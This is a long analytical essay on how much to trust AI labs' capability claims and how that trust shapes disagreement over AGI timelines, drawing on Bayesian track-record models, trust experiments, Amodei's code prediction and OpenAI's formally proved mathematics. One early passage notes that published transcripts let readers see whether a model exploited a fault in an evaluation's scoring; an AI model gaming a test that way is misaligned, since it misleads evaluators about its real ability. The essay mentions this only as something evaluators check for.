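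Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through experts it appoints, and to demand access, including to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers answer Gyges's complaint that a lab can dismiss its examiner.

The European Commission's powers to inspect models don't guarantee that the public will learn much. The law requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and it inspects models to check whether the company has complied or whether the model poses a serious risk, not to estimate when AGI will arrive. The Commission's AI Office has also hired METR for technical assistance and consulted Epoch, so an official European finding could rest partly on the judgement of the evaluators whose independence is already in dispute.

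### What should change a sceptic's mind

A test on questions the lab has never seen should move a sceptic who suspects that the model has memorised the answers or that the lab has trained it for the test. In terms of the earlier table, a fresh test might reduce the chance of an echo from 80 per cent to 20. The evaluator's agreement would then raise belief from 43 per cent to 60 instead of 46. Keeping the questions secret is difficult because the evaluator has to send them to a model the lab controls, and the lab doesn't want to hand over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind to build trust in such tests by running them in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, this can keep each side's secrets from the other, but it can't ensure that the questions measure anything well.

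Published transcripts show what the model was asked to do and each step it took, so a sceptical reader can see whether it solved a problem, received a large hint or exploited a fault in the scoring. The reader no longer has to rely on the evaluator's summary, though whoever selects the transcripts can still choose flattering ones. Transcripts of all 43 runs of a test would therefore be much better evidence than transcripts of the best three. Mathematical proofs require even less trust, because a computer can check them regardless of who wrote them.

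Freedom to publish is most valuable when it is secured before anyone knows the result. If an evaluator announces a test in advance and the lab can't stop it from reporting a failure, readers have a reason to believe a reported success. For sensitive work, a right to describe each redaction and its effect on the conclusions is a fair substitute. Readers should probably care less about who funded an evaluation than about these terms. Epoch took OpenAI's money and published a result that OpenAI would not have chosen. An evaluator with no lab funding can do little for readers if it isn't allowed to show them its evidence.

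People who trust the labs should hold results they like to the same standards as results they don't. If they cite METR's agreement with Anthropic as independent confirmation, they can't dismiss METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence as a quibble. Sceptics who think the labs have captured every evaluator should also give extra weight to an evaluator's criticism of a lab, since it runs against the bias they allege.

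Outside tests have changed opinion about AI before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987 the American military's research agency ran its first speech-to-text benchmark. The most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods, and that result helped bring on a long period of scarce interest and funding. The agency could settle the question because it had a defined task and a rival method to compare. Evaluators can test a claim that a model writes better code than its predecessor in the same way, but they have neither a defined task nor a rival method for a claim that AGI is three years away. Even with METR's measurements of research speed, forecasters must still decide how long the acceleration will last.

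## Should a growing track record end the disagreement over trust?

Forecasters can count how many of a lab's past claims turned out to be true instead of guessing at its motives. Two people who count the same cases should gradually agree on how far to trust the lab, even if they disagreed widely at first.

### Counting the claims that held up

A forecaster can treat a lab's reliability as the unknown proportion of its claims that turn out to be true. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a proportion with a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of past successes and failures. The distribution's average is the successes divided by the total. The forecaster updates it by adding new successes and failures to the old counts.

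Suppose a sceptic trusts a lab as if two of its last ten claims had been true, and a believer trusts it as if eight had been. Their averages are 0.2 and 0.8. Outsiders then check 50 new claims and find that 45 are true. The sceptic now has 47 successes in 60 cases, an average of 0.78, and the believer has 53, an average of 0.88. The table extends the example to shorter and longer records with the same success rate. It also gives the likelihood ratio of the lab's next claim, using Olsson's formula, M / (1 − M).

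| Claims checked | Sceptic's trust | Believer's trust | Sceptic's ratio | Believer's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

At first, the lab's next announcement would move the two in opposite directions. Ten checked claims are enough to stop this by raising the sceptic's trust above one half, though their levels of trust still differ by 30 points. This is the best argument for expecting a track record to end the dispute.

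The example assumes that outsiders would have given each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. If a lab makes only claims that everyone already considers 90 per cent likely, a 90 per cent success rate doesn't show that its word gives outsiders any extra reason to believe a claim.

The sceptic may also dismiss most of the record as irrelevant. Suppose the sceptic counts only ten of the 50 claims, and five of those were true. The sceptic's trust then reaches 0.35, which is still low enough that the next announcement counts as evidence against what it claims. The believer, who counts all 50, is at 0.88, so the gap between them has narrowed only from 60 points to 53.

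The 40 claims that the sceptic left out were all true. A random pick of ten claims would have had about a one in 8,400 chance of including all five false ones. So either the ten are a different kind of claim, such as predictions among routine test scores, or the sceptic chose them after seeing how they turned out. An observer could tell which by asking the sceptic to say in advance which of the next 50 claims will count. If the believer accepted the same ten, the two would stand at 0.35 and 0.65, but they would at least be arguing about the same evidence.

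Believers can make the opposite mistake and count too many cases. Ten scores from one launch share staff and testing software, so they may all be right or wrong together. If the 50 claims came in ten such batches, they might count as only ten independent cases, and the sceptic would be right to stop at 0.55.

### Judging a source without finding out the truth

Counting how often a developer was right works only if people learn which of its claims were true. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) calls this the outcome-based strategy and illustrates it with a new pregnancy test. The maker tries the test on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and records how often the test was positive for those who were and for those who weren't. Those two rates give the test's likelihood ratio. Readers of lab announcements have less data, because labs mostly announce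 successes and outsiders rarely hear what a lab said privately about its failures.

The strategy also needs events that happen repeatedly. Hahn and colleagues say it can't handle the question of whether Oswald murdered Kennedy, for example. It can't handle the arrival of AGI either, because nobody can look up how often a lab has been right about the date.

Experiments suggest that people who can't observe outcomes often trust a source less when it makes a claim they find implausible, as Bob did with the lab. Hahn and colleagues call this belief-based updating, and philosophers have defended it as rational.

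Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 or 90 people who began undecided about one claim. Over 50 rounds, they received evidence that was right 55, 66 or 75 per cent of the time and passed on their conclusions once they felt sure enough. In some groups, everyone always assumed that every source was right 66 per cent of the time. In others, people raised or lowered their trust in a source depending on whether it agreed with them. Each simulated person also had a double who received the same evidence but never talked to anyone. A group counted as polarized if at least one member was more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and another was just as sure that it was false.

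Doubles with fixed trust never polarized, but some groups of doubles who adjusted their trust did. Conversation made polarization more common under both strategies and had a much larger effect than how people assigned trust. Polarization was most common when people both talked and adjusted their trust, increasingly so in larger groups. As in the earlier simulations of readers judging a single source, adjusting trust did little to improve accuracy.

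None of the simulated people ever learned whether the claim was true, so the study shows what to expect without a track record, but not how a group with one would behave. Better evidence from the world reduced both error and polarization. *How Good is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared the strategies for people working alone and found conditions in which none of them helps. With enough independent evidence, even a sceptic who discounts a lab's claims too steeply will reach the truth, but one who wrongly treats those claims as evidence that they are false will not.

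A later track record can also do less to narrow the disagreement if people have already judged unchecked claims by their existing beliefs. Suppose the sceptic and the believer first read 50 unchecked claims, and each marks the plausible ones as true. The sceptic accepts ten and the believer 40. Their averages stay at 0.2 and 0.8, but both now feel as though they had seen 60 cases instead of ten. If outsiders then check 50 more claims and find that 45 are true, the sceptic rises only to 0.52 and the believer to 0.85. The gap is 33 points, but it would have been ten if neither had judged the unchecked claims.

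### Why more cases may not help

In the beta model, a large enough record outweighs any starting opinion. This need not happen in the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, whose readers judge sources by their own slightly biased reasoning. In its main version, a reader's trust in a source settles at

trust = source's accuracy + (reader's bias × source's bias) / accuracy of reader's reasoning

Accuracy here means correlation with the truth, and bias means correlation with one side's preferred answer. Suppose a source has an accuracy of 0.6 and a bias of 0.4 towards fast AI progress. Two readers judge it by their own impressions, which have an accuracy of 0.2. One reader's impressions have a bias of 0.1 towards fast progress, and the other's have a bias of 0.1 against it. The first reader's trust in the source settles at 0.8 and the second's at 0.4.

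The readers reach these levels of trust after an unlimited number of reports, so waiting for more won't bring them together. Better judgement would bring them closer. If their own impressions had an accuracy of 0.8, the same small biases would leave their trust at 0.65 and 0.55. The difference would disappear if the source itself were unbiased.

In another version, readers are unsure how good their own reasoning is. A biased reader may then become overconfident, but never underconfident. She becomes overconfident because her impressions match some sources more closely than she would expect, and she attributes this to having better judgement.

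An agreed outcome avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the reader. But somebody still has to decide whether a prediction came true, and a reader's bias can affect that decision.

### An experiment with unreliable news

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, tested how well people learn about a source when they get feedback. American adults imagined living on a planet where either a blue or a green policy was better in each round. A news station showed them which policy each of its five experts endorsed, and they stated how confident they were that one or the other was better. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations, followed by six test rounds without feedback.

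Each expert was right 75 per cent of the time at the helpful station, 50 per cent at the random station and 25 per cent at the opposite station. The experts at the fourth station favoured blue, endorsing it 90 per cent of the time when it was better and 50 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

One group of 123 people learned the right answer after every round. They came to believe the helpful station, gave little weight to the random one and reversed the advice of the opposite one. They had more trouble with the station that favoured blue. When only three of its five experts endorsed blue, green had about an 81 per cent chance of being better, because the experts would nearly always agree on a good blue policy. Yet people were, on average, close to undecided, and most seem to have missed the bias.

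Another 111 people never learned the answer and saw only the views of an independent panel of five experts. Each expert was right 75 per cent of the time, so the panel's majority was right in about nine rounds out of ten. These people still distinguished the stations somewhat, but they kept giving weight to the random one. For the first half of their time with the opposite station, they did worse than if they had guessed. On average, they made no allowance for the bias towards blue.

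People could have done better with the feedback they had, since an ideal learner would have done nearly as well with the panel as with the right answers. Schulz and colleagues found that participants began by assuming that stations were helpful, and that those with noisier feedback relied on this assumption more.

The station that favoured blue is the closest match for a lab suspected of hype, since it nearly always announced good news when there was some and often when there was none. People also found it the hardest station to learn about. Forecasters get worse feedback than participants got from the independent panel, because many of the commentators who assess a lab's claims rely on the lab's own account. The experiment can't show whether sceptics are equally slow to notice an honest source, because participants had no reason to dislike any station. Their answers to questions about trust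 in real news media also had no clear relation to how they played.

### Amodei's 90 per cent

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". This is one of the few predictions by an AI executive with both a number and a date. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and its answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)".

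Amodei disagreed. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but when his interviewer pressed him, he said it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction was not true of Anthropic as a whole and would probably take nine to 15 months from the original date to come true. Anthropic's later figures show when it did.

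| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood's estimate, partly from talking to staff |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic's own report |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's share prospectus |

The May figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the September figure from Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If the three figures measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic reached 90 per cent about 15 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. He was right about the direction, but it took two and a half to three times as long as the upper end of his forecast. Redwood's critical estimate was also slightly early, or at best accurate.

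Readers who took Amodei to mean all software have a stronger case against him. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a figure of about 30 per cent at Microsoft from the previous April, and a study in *Science* that put the share of AI-written Python functions by Americans on the code-sharing site GitHub at 29 per cent. Two months later, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more favourable. Its writer had planned to revisit the prediction after a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided that AI might well be writing 90 per cent of all new lines by then. Nobody has a count of all the world's code, so this version of the prediction may never be settled.

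A sceptic can therefore record a failure where a believer records a late success. In a record of 60 cases, that disagreement shifts trust by less than two points. It matters much more in a record of executives' dated predictions, which has few entries. Even a failure that both sides accept should have a limited effect if the speaker wasn't certain. Redwood read Amodei as giving about a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, and so a 35 per cent chance of failure. It estimated that its own forecast deserved slightly more than one "bit" of credit over his, meaning that it had given the actual outcome a little over twice the probability he had.

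Redwood Research was more troubled by how Amodei described the result than by the miss itself. Readers can learn from an executive's bold forecasts if the executive admits which ones were wrong, but calling a failed forecast "absolutely true" makes the record harder to use. Redwood also noted that people often misquote Amodei, for instance by leaving out the "may" in his remark about the twelfth month.

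It is unclear how the delay should change forecasts for AGI. In October 2025 Redwood described Anthropic as expecting powerful AI by early 2027, about 16 months away. If the company's predictions take two and a half to three times as long as stated to come true, that suggests 2029. If they run a fixed nine to 12 months late, it suggests late 2027 or early 2028. One prediction isn't enough to choose between these corrections. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is respectable over a decade but large for an event he expects within two years.

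Other predictions are harder to add to a track record because only the developer can tell whether they came true. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicting in April 2025 that AI would "probably … maybe" do half the development on one project within a year.

A prediction can also come true without showing what people assumed it would show. Anthropic's prospectus says that the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code takes little effort to produce when an AI writes it, so such an increase is compatible with overall progress speeding up by a factor of only 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues inferred.

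### OpenAI's mathematics and the use of formal proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

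Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4 per cent, but that is a poor estimate of how many contain errors because specialists could not have read more than a fraction of them in a day. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, so they are closer to one failure than to three. OpenAI had warned readers that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The withdrawals should count against OpenAI's accuracy, but the warning and quick correction should probably count in favour of its candour.

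OpenAI also said it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made reportable progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Labs seldom give such a figure to readers who worry about selective disclosure.

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. The author of such a proof writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. This program would have rejected the sign error. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a theorem that passes is equally secure whatever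 its author's honesty or reputation.

A false theorem has practically no chance of passing the check, however little one trusts the lab, so the likelihood ratio is very large for everyone. Even the sceptic who began with a trust of 0.2, and who would treat OpenAI's word alone as evidence against a theorem, should accept a theorem that passes.

The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. The check also doesn't show how OpenAI obtained the proof. The company estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, but outsiders can't test this while the model is closed. They have less reason to doubt that an AI did the work. To fake hundreds of results, OpenAI would have needed to secretly hire many exceptional mathematicians, which is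 harder to believe than that a model produced them.

Formal proofs are therefore excellent evidence of what the model can do, but very little evidence of OpenAI's honesty. An honest company and a dishonest one would both publish proofs that pass, since anyone could expose one that didn't. A sceptic who added 325 successes to the record and concluded that OpenAI's word was nearly always good would be mistaken, because the company couldn't have got away with lying about those proofs.

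### From one kind of claim to another

The same problem arises whenever readers extend their trust from claims outsiders can check to claims they can't. Labs' scores have mostly held up when others ran the tests, but labs know that someone may rerun the tests, whereas an executive's remark on stage carries no such risk. Redwood Research makes roughly this distinction. It says it believes specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because the company has more ways of preventing falsehoods there, but puts little trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about simple facts.

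Trust in a company's benchmark scores should carry over to some extent to its executives' predictions, because carelessness or dishonesty in one department may well exist in another. A forecaster can allow for this by counting each success of one kind as a fraction of a success of the other. Suppose the sceptic thinks that ten accurate benchmark scores should count for about as much as one accurate prediction by an executive. The 50 checked claims then count as five cases, and the sceptic's trust in the executive rises from 0.2 to 0.43, instead of to 0.78 with full credit. The sceptic would still lean towards disbelieving the next prediction, but the believer could examine the reason and might argue for a fraction of one fifth instead of one tenth. They could test the fraction by checking whether labs with accurate scores also make better predictions, although there are too few labs for a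 firm answer.

The kind of document can matter as much as the speaker. Redwood had asked Anthropic to state its share of AI-written code somewhere more credible than an interview, and a year later the figure appeared in a prospectus, where a false statement could expose the company to lawsuits. The same prospectus says that Anthropic might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Europa Press quotes the company as basing this on internal estimates and on what it expects from future models, not current ones. The legal risk that makes the September code figure believable lends less support to this forecast, because an investor can't prove a forecast was insincere just by showing that it was wrong. Companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned.

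Outsiders can't check claims about unreleased systems at first, but they usually can later. They could compare OpenAI's early figure for o3 with the released product four months later, and they learned more about Mythos once Anthropic sold a version of it. Forecasters could keep a separate record of such early claims and grade each one on release, provided they allow for changes to the model in between. They don't always have to wait, since anybody can check OpenAI's mathematical proofs without access to the model that wrote them, but few of the abilities that matter to a timeline produce output that can be checked this way.

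A record of previews grows slowly. If the sceptic who began at 0.2 counted only previews and the first three all proved accurate, the sceptic's trust would rise to 0.38, compared with 0.85 for the believer. The first six would all have to prove accurate to raise the sceptic's trust to 0.5, the point at which a new preview stops counting as evidence against its own claim. A lab that previews two or three models a year would take two to three years to release six, and by then forecasts of AGI before 2029 would be nearly settled.

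## How much of the disagreement over AGI timelines comes from distrust of labs?

Two people can agree about how honest the labs are and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, for example because one expects AI's skill at mathematics and programming to carry over to other work and the other expects it to stay narrow. Forecasters and commentators have explained their reasons at length during 2026, so one can compare how often they distrust the labs with how often they disagree about what the labs' results imply.

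### Releases as advertising

The most suspicious readers treat every model release as an advertisement, because a lab has spent billions of dollars on the model and hopes to attract billions more. They can point to Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview on the Firefox browser. In a copy of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's defences, the model turned flaws into working attacks 72 per cent of the time. Nearly all the successes used two flaws that no longer exist in the real browser, and when Anthropic removed those two, the model fully succeeded only 4.4 per cent of the time.

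The lower figure also comes from Anthropic. Someone who quotes it against the company accepts that Anthropic measured both numbers correctly, and doubts only that 72 per cent describes what the model could do to a real browser. They are disputing the capability claim, even if they describe their objection as one about hype.

Marcus is most suspicious of executives' predictions. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) accuses Musk of quietly moving the date back, and complains that journalists seldom mention his poor record or ask why his errors tend to raise his share price. Both times, Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no answer.

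Marcus treats research results differently. When OpenAI released its mathematical proofs in October, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, did not dispute them. He objected that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the method would work outside mathematics. He wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or merely a clever use of proof-checking software in a field where computers can check the answers. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempted problems partly addresses the complaint about failures, but it doesn't show whether the method works in other fields.

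In December Marcus told an audience in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He said current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. Those shortcomings would be a reason to expect a later date even if every lab were honest.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* took a milder view, calling statements from the heads of AI companies "a weak data point" because their incentives outweigh their expertise. The commenter preferred surveys of outside experts, including one in which the median expert gave AI only a 50 per cent chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. Distrust does affect the timeline here, because it determines whose forecast the reader adopts.

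### Giving the labs' evidence weight

Mowshowitz found METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about themselves. Others believe the labs but adjust their predicted dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

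Amodei's prediction about code, which came true at Anthropic after 15 to 18 months instead of six, only just fits this rule. The rule comes from near-term predictions, though, and may not hold for AGI, where a small error about the pace of progress can compound for years. Todd also scored his own forecasts from March 2025 and found them too slow. Critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype, so the error he admitted supported his side of the argument.

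The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more than most. In an earlier appearance on the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. (He calls the second milestone superintelligence, but it is close to what the AI Futures Project calls AGI.)

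He cited METR's assessment of Anthropic and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures measure how much staff use AI. Researchers may use seven times as much of a tool that their employer pays for without getting seven times as much from it, so these figures are weaker evidence than METR's estimate that research has sped up.

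Mathematics seems to have persuaded Patel more. He described how AI had gone in three years from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, since a lab can measure whether a new training method works. He also said that OpenAI was producing important results as side projects to "hype up future model releases". Patel and Marcus therefore agree that OpenAI's results are sound and that the company uses them for publicity, but Patel expects similar progress in AI research, while Marcus doesn't know whether the results will generalise.

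### Accepting the results and expecting a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AGI much later than many people who have never worked at a lab do. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode from April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why they expected AGI in 2045 or later. One argument was that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 per cent.

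Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over whether better AI can keep improving itself on a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thought this feedback would probably speed up progress a great deal once AI had automated research, which he considered slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Neither based his position on whether labs report their scores truthfully.

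Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before deciding that people were reading too much into them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). His main objection is that METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, while people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that matches experts in every field. That step may require data from the outside world, which AI cannot collect just by programming faster.

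Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but he points out that it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling that growth would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious figure of seven, but he now finds it implausible, because in Greenblatt's model it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than give up frontier AI. OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs. Tadepalli estimates that the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of headcount, or 30 per cent of the team's computing power, rather than go back from frontier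 AI to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since GPT-5.2 is already a capable assistant and the speed-up over working with no AI must be larger. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher.

A reader can trust everything Anthropic told METR and still choose a modest figure from METR's range of estimates for the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other labs' models. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

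METR's update to its time-horizon tests provided more evidence for a slower spread of skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check and much weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models struggled with open-ended tasks.

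In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers two readers who raised similar doubts in reply to his essay. One uses AI at work every day, sees nothing like the progress Patel describes, and trusts that experience over reports from inside the labs. The other argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into things a computer can measure. This reader could accept all of the labs' reports and still disagree with Patel.

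### What surveys have measured

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date was 2050. Lifland and colleagues gave AGI a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, even though their definition requires more ability than LEAP's. Their forecast is six months newer, which can hardly explain a difference of more than 20 years.

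*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to dividing the disagreement into parts. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. Distrust of labs can contribute only to the second half, along with every other reason experts differ.

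Answers to one of their questions suggest that the other reasons matter a good deal. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The quarter of experts with the fastest forecasts put the chance at 81 per cent, and the slowest quarter put it at 30. They disagreed this widely even though mathematicians can check a proof whoever produces it, so no one would have to trust a lab that announced one. Distrust may still have had some influence, if some experts doubted what labs said about their models' skill at the time. AI solved one of the problems within about a year, so the experts with the slowest forecasts seem to have been much too cautious.

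A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also found that benchmark results had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. Forecasters who heavily discounted the labs' claims would make this kind of error, but so would forecasters who believed every published score and expected progress to slow.

Comparing people inside and outside the industry would not isolate the effect of trust either. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including 57 industry professionals, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. Even if all 57 industry professionals worked at leading labs, they might expect AGI sooner because they joined a lab believing AGI was near, because they own shares, or because they have seen unreleased models. Outsiders who trusted the labs completely would still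 not have seen those models.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists said what would enable or block AGI. Their answers can show which obstacles they expect, but could easily omit distrust of a lab, because that distrust is not an obstacle to building AGI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute also ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchanged arguments about existential risks. The tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. This is a good way to find out which arguments persuade people, but participants who discuss everything at once may change several beliefs together. None of these designs varied only who reported a result while keeping the result the same, so none can measure how much distrust of labs adds to the disagreement.

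### Which pattern is most common?

The best available evidence is therefore what named people say about their reasons. The table lists eight cases in which someone doubted a lab's claim or the conclusions others drew from it.

| Case | What the person accepts | What the person doubts | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus on Musk's predictions | Very little | The forecast and the motive | Steep discounting |
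| Commenter on company leaders | Their expertise | Their timelines | Steep discounting |
| Kokotajlo on Anthropic's staff survey | That AI speeds up coding | A fourfold gain | Discounting |
| Todd on company leaders | The direction of their forecasts | Their exact dates | Mild discounting |
| Marcus on OpenAI's mathematics | The proofs | That the method is general | Dispute over meaning |
| Erdil on an intelligence explosion | That AI can help with AI research | That software alone can sustain rapid gains | Dispute over meaning |
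| Tadepalli on METR's assessment | Faster progress at Anthropic | Its cause, and that superintelligence follows | Dispute over meaning |
| Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* | OpenAI's and Google's internal data | Forecasts based on benchmark trends | Dispute over meaning |

Four of these are cases of discounting and four are disputes over what an accepted result implies. None is a clear reversal. Even Marcus, who thinks Musk's predictions are worthless, does not claim that AGI must be further away because Musk says it is close.

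Whether someone discounts companies' claims is also a poor guide to whether they expect AGI early or late. Kokotajlo and Todd both discount what companies say, yet take early AGI seriously. Erdil, Tadepalli and Naam reject the fastest forecasts but accept much of the labs' own evidence. Marcus discounts the companies' claims and rejects the fastest forecasts. In these cases, how people interpret the results is a better guide to their timelines than how honest they think the labs are.

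Eight cases are too few to calculate a meaningful percentage, and they probably understate outright distrust. Someone who believes the labs make everything up has little reason to spend a week analysing the labs' figures, so most people who publish careful arguments already think the figures are worth analysing.

Even with complete information, one might not be able to assign a fixed share of a disagreement to distrust. Suppose a believer is 90 per cent sure that a reported acceleration is real. She gives AGI by 2030 a 60 per cent chance if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't, so her forecast is 55 per cent. A sceptic is only 50 per cent sure that the acceleration is real, and gives AGI by 2030 a 25 per cent chance if it is and 5 per cent if it isn't, so his forecast is 15 per cent. If he came to trust the report as much as she does, his forecast would rise only to 23 per cent, closing eight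 of the 40 points between them. But if he first adopted her estimates of the chance of AGI with and without a real acceleration, his forecast would rise to 35 per cent, and matching her trust would then close the remaining 20 points. Distrust therefore accounts for either a fifth or half of the gap, depending on which difference is removed first.

### Testing for motivated trust and distrust

A single forecast seldom reveals the forecaster's motives, but outsiders can check whether the person also doubts lab statements that support their own view. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the fastest forecasts are wrong. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates based on METR's tests give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A sceptic who finds this convincing but dismisses the same companies' reports of acceleration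 as marketing needs to explain why they trust the data but not the reports.

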